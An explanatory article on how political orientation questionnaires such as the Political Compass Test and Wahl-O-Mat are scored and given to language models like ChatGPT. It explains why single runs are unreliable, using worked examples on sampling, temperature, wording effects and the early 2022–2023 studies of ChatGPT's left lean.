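# Political orientation tests of large language models and the unreliability of single runs

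## How political orientation tests work and how a model's answers are drawn

A political orientation test is a questionnaire that uses a person's opinions on a list of statements to place them on a political map or to rank parties by how far they agree with that person. Since late 2022, researchers have given such tests to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and most models have come out left of centre. Hanna and Hanna (2026) write in *Stability and Political Orientation of International LLMs* that most earlier studies converge on this finding.

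Whether a chatbot "scored left" on a political orientation test depends on how the test calculates scores and where its makers put the middle. It also depends on chance, because a language model draws its answers from a probability distribution. A second run, meaning another complete pass through the same test, can therefore give the model a different political position.

### The Political Compass Test

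The best-known instrument in this research is the Political Compass Test, a free online questionnaire available since 2001. It consists of 62 single-sentence statements. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) count 18 on personal social values, 14 on the economy, 12 on wider society, 7 on one's country and the world, 6 on sex and 5 on religion. According to *PRISM* (2024), "The freer the market, the freer the people" gauges economic preferences, and "all authority should be questioned" gauges social ones. Respondents answer each statement with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree" and have no neutral option.

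Each answer carries a fixed number of points on one of two axes. The website adds up the points and reports a score between −10 and +10 for each axis. The economic axis runs from left to right and the social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. For example, strong agreement with the free-market statement might add 1 point on the economic axis and plain agreement 0.5, while plain disagreement might subtract 0.5 and strong disagreement 1. A respondent who disagrees with that statement and most others like it ends up with a negative economic score. The real point values are proprietary, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed them closely from the scores that the website returns. Most language models get two negative scores, which put them in the left-libertarian quadrant. *PRISM* gives Gandhi as the standard example of that quadrant.

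"Left" on this test therefore refers only to economic views, a narrower meaning than the word has in a newspaper. The Political Compass, the website that runs the test, says it added the social scale because a single left-right line lumps economics together with social attitudes. Its example is France's National Front, which people call far right although its economic policies have at times been to the left of the Socialist Party's. In the weights that Debevc and colleagues recovered, no statement counts on both axes, so a permissive answer about sex outside marriage moves a model toward the libertarian end of the social axis without changing its economic score.

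The lack of a neutral option matters more for a chatbot than for a person. Because respondents can't answer "neutral" to any of the 62 statements, they can score near the centre of the map only if their answers cancel out. This can happen when a respondent has mild, mixed opinions, has strong opinions that offset each other, or guesses. Debevc and colleagues therefore warn against calling small models centrist when they score near the centre, since these models may not have responded to the content of the statements.

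Faulborn, Sen and colleagues state in *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) that the Political Compass Test is not a scientific instrument. They find little documentation of how its makers developed the statements, how they pretested them, or on whom, which a survey methodologist would want to know before trusting a score. They also object to irrelevant statements, such as one about whether astrology explains many things accurately, and to loaded ones, which push the respondent toward a particular answer. In *Why We Made the Political Coordinates Test* (2016), CelebrityTypes makes the same complaint about loaded questions in a competing test. One question assumes that free-market policies conflict with the interests of ordinary people, so someone who rejects that premise has no way to answer. CelebrityTypes was promoting its own product, but the objection doesn't depend on its authority. As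 far as Debevc and colleagues could establish, nobody has substantially revised the Political Compass Test's statements or weights since 2001, although some of the controversies behind the statements have faded and newer ones are not covered.

The Political Compass presents its test as applicable to all democracies, but researchers who use it mostly claim less. Hanna and Hanna treat it as a standardised rule of thumb for comparing systems and do not regard it as academically validated in the strict sense. Röttger and colleagues add that many of the alternatives look worse. The political coordinates test, which several studies of language models have used, is on a website that also offers a test of which Greek god the visitor resembles. The Political Compass can reasonably be used to show that one model answers differently from another, or that the same model's answers have changed from one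 year to the next, but it is much weaker evidence of how far left any model is in absolute terms.

### Party questionnaires

A party questionnaire, or voting advice application, compares a user's answers with those of real parties instead of placing the user on abstract axes. The most relevant example here is Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) owns. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf explains that each election gets its own version, which goes online a few weeks before the vote. According to bpb's *Wie funktioniert der Wahl-O-Mat?*, the user answers 38 statements with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral", or skips them. The parties have answered the same statements.

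Under the scoring rule published in bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022), a party earns 2 points for each statement it answers the same way as the user, 1 point if exactly one of the two is neutral, and 0 if one agrees and the other disagrees. The percentage of agreement is the party's total divided by the highest possible total. The following example applies the rule to three invented statements, with a language model as the user.

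| Statement | Model | Party A | Party B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build more wind farms | agree | agree | neutral | 2 | 1 |
| Lower the voting age to 16 | neutral | agree | neutral | 1 | 2 |
| Cut income tax | disagree | agree | disagree | 0 | 2 |
| Total out of 6 | | | | 3 (50%) | 5 (83%) |

Party B is the model's closest match. If the model answers "agree" to the tax statement on the next run and keeps its other two answers, Party A rises to 5 points and Party B falls to 3, making Party A the closest match. One changed answer out of 38 has a smaller effect. It moves a party's score by at most 2 points out of 76, or 2.6 percentage points, and the gap between two parties that disagree on the statement by up to twice that. This is still enough to swap two parties with close scores, so a study that reports only the top match reports the least stable part of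 the result.

Users can also mark a statement as important, which makes it count double, or skip it, which removes it from both the total and the maximum. In bpb's worked example, the user skips two statements and doubles seven, which makes the maximum 86, so a party with 29 points has an agreement of 33.7%. A chatbot will sometimes decline to take a side, and the researcher testing it must decide whether to record that as "neutral" or as a skipped statement. If the model's "neutral" on the voting age in the table above is recorded as a skip instead, Party A's agreement stays at 50% but Party B's drops from 83% to 75%.

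One way to avoid relying on single answers is to score the model's probabilities. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) applied the official Wahl-O-Mat rule to language models this way, with all 38 statements in German and a maximum of 76 points. If a model would agree with a statement 70% of the time, stay neutral 10% of the time and disagree 20% of the time, a party that agrees receives 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.2 = 1.5 points.

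Questionnaires in other countries calculate the match differently. Switzerland's Smartvote measures the distance between two sets of answers, divides it by the largest possible distance, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100. Coding the answers in the table as 2 for agree, 1 for neutral and 0 for disagree, and using straight-line distance, gives Party A a 35% match with the model and Party B a 71% match, compared with 50% and 83% under the German rule. Party B still ranks higher, but percentages from two such tools should not be compared directly. Neither tool has a zero point that means "centrist". Each produces a list of parties, and people call the result "left" only by looking at which parties rank highest.

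### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. The model first takes in all the text so far, which in this setting means the instructions, the statement and the list of options. It then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The scores can be positive or negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

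$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates, so the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature $T$ is a setting that controls how random the choice is.

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy example in which four candidate tokens, each an action of a customer service program, have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. If we replace the actions with the answer labels of the Political Compass Test, the same scores give the following:

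| Answer | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 2.5 | 63.7% | 86.9% |
| Disagree | 1.35 | 20.2% | 8.7% |
| Strongly agree | 1.0 | 14.2% | 4.3% |
| Strongly disagree | −1.0 | 1.9% | 0.1% |

At temperature 1, the exponentials of the four scores are exp(2.5) ≈ 12.18, exp(1.35) ≈ 3.86, exp(1) ≈ 2.72 and exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. They sum to about 19.13, so the probability of "agree" is 12.18 / 19.13 ≈ 0.637. At temperature 0.5, every score doubles before the same calculation. "Agree" is about three times as likely as "disagree" at temperature 1 and about ten times as likely at 0.5. Lower temperatures favour the highest-scoring answer even more, and higher ones make the probabilities more equal.

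The computer then lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, generates a pseudo-random number in that range, and picks the answer whose segment contains the number. At temperature 1, "agree" occupies the segment from 0 to 0.637 and "disagree" the segment from 0.637 to 0.839, so if the number is 0.70, the model answers "disagree". At temperature 0.5, "agree" extends to 0.869, so the same number produces "agree".

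The chance that two runs at temperature 1 give the same answer to the statement in the table is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.637² + 0.202² + 0.142² + 0.019², or about 47%. At temperature 0.5 it is about 76%. At temperature 1, the model also takes the opposite side on roughly one run in five. On many statements, a real model will favour one answer much more strongly and give it almost every time. The results of a whole test vary between runs because of the statements on which two answers have similar scores.

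Many systems discard the least likely tokens before the draw. One common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. With that share at 80% in the example above, "agree" and "disagree" would remain, with probabilities of about 76% and 24%, and the two strong answers could never appear. Each token drawn also becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. When a model may explain itself before it chooses an option, an early word drawn by chance can influence the rest of the response, including the choice.

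Some researchers compute the average answer without drawing any. Debevc and colleagues take the scores that a model assigns to the four answer labels, apply the softmax to those four alone, and calculate the average position that endless repetition would give. This requires the model's internal scores, which a chat website does not provide. Researchers who use a chat website see one drawn answer at a time and usually cannot control the temperature.

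### Why temperature zero does not settle the matter

One way to remove chance is to set the temperature to zero. The formula would then require division by zero, so software instead picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. In principle, the same prompt then always gives the same answer.

In practice, a model's answers often vary even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports this variation in commercial model services. It arises because computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add several numbers can change the last digit of the sum. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A busy server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the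 order of the additions. Willison, a software developer, quotes the company's main conclusion that batch size varies with the load on the server. The resulting differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they can reverse the order of two top tokens with almost equal scores, after which the rest of the answer may diverge.

Even if greedy decoding were perfectly repeatable, it would hide how close the choice between two answers was. It selects "agree" every time, whether the model's probabilities favor "agree" over "disagree" by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1. Fixing the seed, the starting value of the pseudo-random number generator, lets someone else reproduce a run under controlled conditions, but that run is still only one of many possible draws.

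### Chance error and systematic error

Suppose a model averages −3 on the economic axis over many runs, but one run scores −2.4 and the next −3.5. This variation under identical prompts and settings is sampling noise. It pushes some runs left and others right, so averaging many independent runs reduces it. A single-run evaluation reports one run with no measure of how much another would differ, so readers cannot tell how large the noise is. Such evaluations were common. Röttger and colleagues reviewed the twelve papers that had used the Political Compass Test on language models by February 2024. Eight did not report their generation settings, and six of those eight very likely used a temperature above zero and gave the model each prompt only once.

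A systematic error shifts every run in the same direction. In an extreme example from Debevc and colleagues, a model ignores the statements and always chooses the first option, which in the usual order is "strongly disagree". It scores about 0 on the economic axis of the Political Compass Test and +4.36 on the social axis, well into the authoritarian half of the map. Its runs agree perfectly, and the average of a thousand of them is still +4.36, so stable results don't show that the measurement is accurate.

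Debevc and colleagues correct for a model's habit of picking the first position or a favourite label by presenting the options in both orders, reversing the answer labels, and averaging over the four arrangements, so that the habit cancels out. This doesn't correct for a habit of agreeing with every statement, because agreement has a political meaning wherever it appears in the list of options. Faulborn and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 rewrite each statement into its political opposite. They subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree, separately for left-wing and right-wing statements. Their overall measure is the right-wing figure minus the left-wing figure, divided by two, which gives a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% has a left-wing figure of 0.4. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing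 statements and disagrees with 50%, its right-wing figure is −0.2 and its overall result is −0.3. A model that agrees with 80% of the statements on each side and disagrees with the rest gets 0.6 for both figures and an overall result of zero.

Wording is the most troublesome case. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, found that changes to the standard generation settings had minimal effect on a model's scores, whereas the phrasing of the prompt could shift them significantly. If every run uses the same phrasing, whatever that phrasing does to the answers is present in every run. Debevc and colleagues express the distinction as a sum, in which $C$ is the model's coordinate on one axis and $s$ is a particular way of putting the test:

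$$\mathrm{Var}[C] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}[C \mid s]\big] + \mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s]\big)$$

The first term on the right is the average variance of the answers when the prompt stays fixed. The second is the variance of the averages that different prompts produce. If two equally likely phrasings have average scores of −2 and −4, and single runs scatter around each average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 1, so phrasing accounts for four fifths of the variance. A researcher who runs only the first phrasing a hundred times will estimate its average precisely but won't find out that the other phrasing averages −4.

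Varying the phrasing from run to run shows how much error the phrasing causes, and averaging the results partly reduces that error. More runs don't correct flaws in the questionnaire itself, such as loaded statements.

### What counts as the middle

Even a measurement free of both kinds of error would not show that a model is biased, because bias is a distance from a reference point, and studies use different reference points.

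The simplest reference point is the zero of the scale. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) tests whether the average scores of a group of models differ from a "politically neutral" value of 0. The makers of the Political Compass chose where to put its zero and have declined to move it with "prevailing political winds". It does not mark the average citizen of any country, and Debevc and colleagues see no reason to assume that it matches the average leaning of today's public, which differs between societies. The two can be far apart. The Political Compass' own commentary, *The US Presidential Election 2024* (2024), calls the Democratic ticket of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz centrist but also places it to the right of many European conservative parties. A model could therefore score clearly left of zero and be close to the ordinary voter in one country but far from the ordinary voter in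 another.

The alternative is to measure the public's views and set the centre of the scale by them. Pew Research Center's 2012 quiz for Americans centres each scale on the mean score of registered voters. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to chatbots by comparing their answers on policy questions with those of 60,000 respondents to the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. People who call themselves strong Republicans average around +4.2 on its scale, and strong Democrats around −3. The most liberal models, including GPT-4o, score well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The most conservative, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, score only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. This is better evidence of a left lean than a negative score on the Political Compass because it compares models with people who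 answered policy questions in a survey, but it only shows a lean relative to Americans in 2022.

A study can also compare models' answers with those of a parliament's members. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) placed 66 models on a map that it derived from the Smartvote answers of Swiss members of parliament. All 66 fell in one narrow region on the centre-left, away from the parliament's midpoint. The parties closest to the models' average position on the map were the Green Liberals and the Centre, neither of which is a left-wing party. But when the study counted agreement statement by statement, the models tended to agree most with the Social Democrats and the Greens. Whether the same answers look "left" or "moderate" therefore depends partly on which calculation a reader sees.

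All these measures treat the middle of a distribution as neutral, which some researchers reject. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate views between left and right are themselves a political position. Stray (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, defines neutrality by people's approval instead of by position on an axis. Under this definition, a neutral answer on a controversial issue wins as much approval as possible from the opposing groups while keeping their approval balanced. Using 208,152 ratings from 7,434 participants, Stray found that on each of the 20 issues studied, an AI response could win high approval from both sides, even though they disagreed strongly about the issue itself. Answers that both sides accept often set out more than one view. The Political Compass Test has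 no option for this, so a model that explains both positions and declines to choose has given an invalid answer under the test's rules.

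## The first questionnaires given to ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the first political quiz results appeared within a week. According to UnHerd (2022), David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, published them in a blog post on 5 December. In Reason's *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?*, he described four quizzes: the Political Compass Test, Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz, the Political Spectrum Quiz and the World's Smallest Political Quiz. All four classified ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning. The answers were against the death penalty, for example, and for a minimum wage, abortion rights and higher taxes on the rich. When Rozado asked ChatGPT about its political preferences, it claimed to be neutral.

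The answers already varied from one user to another. ChatGPT answered "disagree" when Rozado entered the statement "the freer the market, the freer the people". When a journalist at UnHerd entered the same statement, it answered "strongly disagree" and added a justification. The journalist attributed the difference to each user's earlier conversation with the chatbot, but a random draw between two likely answers could also have produced it.

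### Rozado's three rounds of tests

Rozado repeated the four quizzes about two weeks later. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias*, he wrote in his newsletter that three of the four results had moved toward the centre, and he suspected that OpenAI had moderated the model. His later journal paper, *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), gives the number as two. In January he gave ChatGPT a larger set of questionnaires, and the results were clearly on the left. He then described his December analyses as preliminary and based on limited data.

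The journal paper is based on the January round, in which Rozado gave 15 tests, 14 in English and one in Spanish, to the version of ChatGPT dated 9 January 2023. He typed in the questions, often adding "please choose one of the following" to push the model toward taking a stance, and entered its replies into the online tests. Fourteen tests classified the answers as left-leaning, and the Nolan Test rated them moderate. The January version refused to answer some of the Pew quiz's questions, so for that test Rozado used answers from the 15 December version.

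The 15 tests overlap, so the 14 that agreed are not 14 independent confirmations. Six of the tests come from a single website, IDRlabs, and one of those is the Spanish counterpart of another. Rozado also used similar forced-choice prompts throughout, so any distortion caused by forcing a choice could have affected most of the results. The agreement between tests is good evidence that the lean did not come from the peculiarities of one questionnaire, but weaker evidence about how the model would respond to other prompts.

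The journal paper gives one result per test. Rozado repeated some tests by hand and saw "only mild variability", but he reported no figures and said OpenAI's usage limits had kept him from investigating further. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a policy brief for the Manhattan Institute, also reports that repeated tests gave similar results, without giving numbers. Rozado published the ChatGPT dialogues in *Responses of ChatGPT to 15 political orientation tests* (Rozado, 2023), so readers can check the answers behind each result. In his 2024 survey of 24 models, he gave each test ten times.

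In the policy brief, Rozado also took a close relative of ChatGPT and trained it further on 354 right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 longer texts with a similar slant. The computing cost less than $300. He then gave this model, RightWingGPT, tests that he had not used in the training. It consistently chose right-leaning answers and landed on the right of the Political Compass. The tests therefore do not place every chatbot on the left.

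### ChatGPT and the German parties

In January 2023, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte compared ChatGPT with real parties in *The political ideology of conversational AI* (2023). They gave it the 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat for Germany's 2021 federal election, the 30 from its Dutch counterpart, StemWijzer, for that year's general election, and the 62 from the Political Compass Test. They registered their plans before each of three experiments, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Their prompts told ChatGPT to answer only with the listed options, but it often added a justification.

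Hartmann and colleagues gave ChatGPT three questionnaires containing 130 different political statements. The 630 statements mentioned in the paper's abstract include repeats, because they used the German statements and the Political Compass six times each and the Dutch statements once.

In the main German run, ChatGPT agreed with 20 statements, disagreed with five and stayed neutral on 13. For example, it supported higher taxes on air traffic and opposed abolishing family reunification for recognised refugees. The official scoring rule put the Greens first with 72.4% agreement, followed by the Left with 67.1%. Hartmann and colleagues then made five more runs. One repeated the original prompts exactly, and the others reversed the order of the statements, added "please respond" and "thank you", negated each statement, or translated the prompts into Spanish.

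| Run | Greens | Left | Social Democrats | Christian Democrats | Free Democrats | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 72.4% | 67.1% | 64.5% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 38.2% |
| Exact repeat | 65.8% | 63.2% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 51.3% | 44.7% |
| Reverse order | 71.1% | 71.1% | 60.5% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 36.8% |
| Polite wording | 78.9% | 73.7% | 65.8% | 48.7% | 51.3% | 31.6% |
| Negated | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.5% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 38.2% |
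| Spanish | 71.1% | 71.1% | 65.8% | 56.6% | 51.3% | 39.5% |

In every row, the Greens, the Left and the Social Democrats are the top three, and the AfD, a nationalist party, is last. The Greens' lead over the AfD ranges from 21 to 47 percentage points.

A habit of agreeing cannot account for this pattern, although ChatGPT agreed with four times as many German statements as it disagreed with. Based on the party positions printed in the paper, a user who agreed with all 38 statements would match the Social Democrats at 65.8%, the Greens at 63.2% and the AfD at 50%, so agreement alone would put two left-of-centre parties at the top without any political lean. But when the statements were negated, agreeing with all of them would have produced a 36.8% match with the Greens, and ChatGPT's match was 75%.

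The paper's comparison with German voters is less convincing. Hartmann and colleagues turned the agreement scores into "choice probabilities" by dividing each party's score by the sum of all six. The Left's 67.1% became 19.0%, which is 13.7 points above its share of the vote among these parties, and they present this as ChatGPT's strongest deviation from the electorate. Most of this gap comes from the formula, since someone who agreed equally with all six parties would get 16.7% for each, already 11.4 points above the Left's vote share.

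### The exact repeat

Only the second row of the table measures sampling noise in the German results, because the prompts stayed the same. Agreement with the Greens fell by 6.6 points and agreement with the AfD rose by 6.5, which cut the gap between them from 34 points to 21. A 6.6-point difference between two runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4.7 points between runs (6.6 divided by the square root of 2), although an estimate from two runs is very rough.

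Hartmann and colleagues presented the other four variants as checks on wording and order. Polite wording raised the Greens' score by 6.6 points from the main run, the same change as in the exact repeat, and the other three variants changed it by less than 3. One run of each variant is therefore not enough to separate a wording effect from chance. Noise of this size could also hide a moderate effect, so the results don't show that wording is harmless. The paper's error bars are standard errors over all six runs, so they don't separate wording effects from chance either.

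### The Dutch parties and the Political Compass

In the Dutch questionnaire, ChatGPT agreed most with GroenLinks, the Dutch greens, at 47%. The Socialist Party and the Labour Party followed at 40% each. These figures are lower than the German ones partly because they count only identical answers, and ChatGPT was neutral on 11 of the 30 statements while the parties rarely were. GroenLinks matched ChatGPT on 14 statements and the Socialist Party on 12, a difference of two answers.

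For *ChatGPT's left-leaning liberal bias* (2023), Merel van den Broek, a master's student in Leiden, gave ChatGPT the same 2021 questionnaire. Its top parties were the Socialist Party, Denk and the social-liberal D66, according to Leiden University's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias in Stemwijzer voting advice application* (2023). The right-wing parties JA21, BBB and FVD came last. Both tests placed ChatGPT on the left but matched it most closely with different parties. Hartmann and colleagues had left out parties with less than 5% of the vote, which explains why Denk was missing from their list, but the list did include GroenLinks and D66.

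The Political Compass gave similar results. Hartmann and colleagues ran the test once in its original form and once in each of five variants, and ChatGPT stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant all six times. Röttger and colleagues point out, however, that it looked substantially more centrist when the statements were negated. One negated statement was that globalisation should primarily serve "trans-national corporations rather than humanity". ChatGPT's agreement with the German left-wing parties did not fall under negation, so the shift may be specific to how it handles the Compass statements. It may also be chance, since the negated version was run only once.

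In April 2023, *The politics of AI*, from the US think tank Brookings, tested opposite statements more thoroughly. It gave ChatGPT an assertion and its opposite in separate chats, three times each, and told it to reply "Support" or "Not support" based on facts alone. On abortion rights, undocumented immigration and taxes on high incomes, ChatGPT supported the left-leaning assertion and rejected its opposite. But on all three tries it rejected both "a universal basic income would be good policy" and the claim that it would be bad policy. A questionnaire containing only one of those statements would have recorded a definite opinion, and repeating it would have given the same result.

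### What one pass can establish

One run of a questionnaire is a poor measure of any single answer but a better measure of overall direction, because chance errors on different statements partly cancel out. In the main German run, the Greens scored 55 of 76 points, the Left 51 and the AfD 29. Reversing one answer on a statement that divides two parties changes the gap between them by 4 points, so the AfD would have overtaken the Greens only if ChatGPT had reversed at least seven such answers, all in the same direction. The Left could have drawn level with the Greens through a single reversal. For example, ChatGPT agreed that the state should go on collecting church tax, as the Greens did and the Left did not. If it had disagreed, both parties would have scored 53 points.

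Random variations in the answers cancel out less well when the whole questionnaire is given in one conversation, because an unusual early answer can influence later ones. The 38 answers then contain less independent information than 38 answers from separate conversations would.

Still, by early 2023 there was solid evidence that ChatGPT leaned left on these tests. The lean appeared on two countries' party questionnaires and most of Rozado's quizzes, and it persisted when the statements were negated. In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe later put each statement of the 2025 Wahl-O-Mat to three models 100 times and found the same order among German parties, with the highest agreement scores for the Greens and Social Democrats and the lowest for the AfD.

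The ranking of parties with similar scores was much less secure. The Greens came first in all six German runs but shared first place with the Left in three of them, one more tie than the paper's text counts. Over the six runs, the Greens averaged 72.4% and the Left 70.2%. The Christian Democrats and Free Democrats changed order from run to run. The data therefore supported the claim that ChatGPT's answers are closer to the Greens than to the AfD, but not the stronger claim that ChatGPT would vote Green.

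ChatGPT's exact position was also uncertain. Röttger and colleagues recorded its approximate Political Compass coordinates, with the economic score first, as (−7, −5) in Hartmann and colleagues' test and (−5, −5) in Rozado's. Neither study measured how much identical runs varied on that test, so the two-point difference in economic score could reflect the prompt, the version of ChatGPT or chance alone.

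A trend between versions is even harder to establish, because the difference between two single runs contains the noise of both. In the clearest example, Rozado's December results moved toward the centre on two or three quizzes, which led him to suspect that OpenAI had intervened, but a few weeks later the model was back on the left. The versions may have differed, but the exact repeat of the German questionnaire shows that single runs could have moved that much without any change to the model.

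In *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT*, Fujimoto and Takemoto (2023) examined whether ChatGPT had changed. In May 2023 they gave seven of Rozado's tests to a version from March, 20 times each, and scored the most frequent valid answer to each question. On the IDRlabs political coordinates test, the model scored 2.8% right-wing and 11.1% liberal, whereas Rozado had found about 30% left-wing and 45% liberal. On the Political Compass it remained clearly left-libertarian, at 30.0% left and 48.2% libertarian. They suggest this is because the Political Compass has no neutral option, since the model mostly chose neutral answers on the English coordinates test.

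Fujimoto and Takemoto attributed the overall shift toward the centre to OpenAI's updates. The change from 30% left-wing to slightly right-wing is large, and an update is a plausible cause. But they also used a different prompt and a different way of combining answers, and accessed the model through OpenAI's programming interface instead of the chat window. They could not run the January version 20 times under the same conditions because it was no longer available. Repeating the test made the newer result more precise, but the spread of the older result remained unknown.

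Euronews (2025) reported that researchers in China later asked several ChatGPT models the Political Compass questions over 3,000 times each. They found a significant shift to the right across versions, although the models remained in the left-libertarian quadrant.

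## One hundred runs of the Political Compass in a 2023 study of ChatGPT, and the objections to it

In August 2023, *Public Choice* published *More human than human*, in which Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) tried to account for chance by giving ChatGPT the Political Compass Test 100 times. They reported a "significant and systematic political bias" toward the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and the Labour Party in the UK. Motoki says in PsyPost's *Scientists reveal ChatGPT's left-wing bias and how to jailbreak it* that the project grew out of a conversation about people who reported political bias but showed only a single interaction. The Washington Post and Forbes covered the findings. Critics soon argued that the results were a product of the prompt, which had the same structure in all 100 runs.

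### How the study measured bias

Motoki and colleagues compared the answers ChatGPT gave by default, without a political role, with the answers it attributed to a Democrat or a Republican. They counted it as bias if the default answers resembled one party's and not the other's. This method requires only statements that Democrats and Republicans answer differently. It does not use the model's score on the Compass, so the result does not depend on where the Compass puts its zero or how many points each answer carries.

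The researchers collected all the answers with one prompt, which listed the 62 statements and asked the model to repeat each one and give its own choice, an average Democrat's choice and an average Republican's choice. They sent the prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. They shuffled the statements before each run so that none was always near the top or bottom of the list, but they always put the Democrat before the Republican. They coded "strongly disagree" as 0, "disagree" as 1, "agree" as 2 and "strongly agree" as 3.

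### How much the runs differed

The answers varied a great deal. These are the averages over 100 runs for five of the statements, with the standard deviation of the default answers, or how far single answers typically fall from their average.

| Statement (shortened) | Default | Standard deviation | Democrat | Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Globalisation should serve humanity before corporations | 1.78 | 0.91 | 2.01 | 2.41 |
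| I'd always support my country, right or wrong | 1.42 | 0.81 | 1.43 | 2.41 |
| From each according to ability, to each according to need | 1.87 | 0.71 | 2.35 | 1.01 |
| Same-sex couples should be able to adopt | 1.95 | 0.26 | 2.29 | 1.16 |
| It's natural for children to keep some secrets | 2.01 | 0.10 | 2.07 | 1.51 |

On the first three statements, the default answers ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", so one run is very weak evidence of the model's usual answer. On the last statement, the model chose "agree" 99 times and "strongly agree" once, so one run would have been enough to find its usual answer. Across all 62 statements, the standard deviation ranged from 0.10, on this last statement, to 0.91, among the first three.

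This spread reflects both sampling noise and the order of the statements, which changed from run to run. Earlier answers can influence later ones, so a new order can change the results even if the random draw stays the same. Repeating a single order would have separated the two sources, but the study did not do this.

Motoki and colleagues also calculated where each run would fall on the Compass. Runs of the same persona landed in different places, sometimes on opposite sides of an axis, so a single run could have misled someone about which side a persona was on. This is good evidence for the researchers' complaint about single interactions. The default runs overlapped heavily with those of the average Democrat.

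### What the bootstrap adds

The researchers used the bootstrap to estimate how uncertain the average of the 100 answers to each statement was. In this method, a computer draws 100 answers at random from the original 100, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some answers come up several times and others not at all. The computer does this 1,000 times and averages each sample. The spread of the 1,000 averages is an estimate of the standard error of the original average.

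For the statement about children's secrets, for example, the original sample contains 99 twos and one three. A new sample has about a 37% chance of missing the three, for an average of 2.00; a 37% chance of including it once, for an average of 2.01; and an 18% chance of including it twice, for an average of 2.02. Across 1,000 samples, the averages have a mean of about 2.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.01.

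In this case, dividing the standard deviation of the answers by the square root of their number is a shortcut to the same result, 0.10 / 10 = 0.01. For the statement about globalisation, the standard error is about 0.09, so the average of 1.78 is fairly precise even though individual answers ranged over the whole scale.

That precision comes from the 100 runs. The bootstrap measures it but adds no information about the model, because it only redraws answers the model has already given. Increasing the number of resamples from 1,000 to a million would not make the average more accurate. For each statement, the researchers used the mean of the 1,000 averages as the model's answer. This mean is practically identical to the plain average of the 100 answers.

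### Comparing the default answers with each party's

The main analysis is a regression, which fits a straight line through 62 points, one per statement:

$$D_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 P_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $D_i$ is the average default answer to statement $i$, $P_i$ is the average answer for one of the parties, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the distance of the point from the line. The slope $\beta_1$ is the change in the default answer when the party's answer rises by one. Motoki and colleagues also report a standardised slope, which with a single predictor equals the correlation. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if the two sets of answers have no linear relationship, and −1 if the points lie exactly on a falling line.

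| Persona | Slope | Constant | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Democrat | 0.838 | 0.123 | 0.96 |
| Radical Democrat | 0.601 | 0.478 | 0.94 |
| Average Republican | −0.193 | 1.679 | −0.12 |
| Radical Republican | −0.916 | 2.793 | −0.86 |

The study's main result is the contrast between a correlation of 0.96 for the average Democrat and one of −0.12 for the average Republican. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the answers the model attributes to an average Republican are almost no help in predicting its default answers. This does not mean that the default answers oppose Republican ones.

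The correlation of 0.96 would be just as high if the default answers were always a milder version of the Democrat's, so it does not show that the answers are the same. On the statement about ability and need, for example, the default average was 1.87 and the Democrat's was 2.35.

The researchers added the radical personas as a "dose-response" test, reasoning that a stronger political role should produce a stronger effect. It did for the Republicans, where the correlation fell from −0.12 to −0.86. For the Democrats, the correlation hardly changed, but the slope dropped from 0.838 to 0.601, which Motoki and colleagues interpret as weaker agreement. Most of that drop occurs because the radical persona's answers are more extreme, which flattens the line even when the pattern of agreement stays nearly the same.

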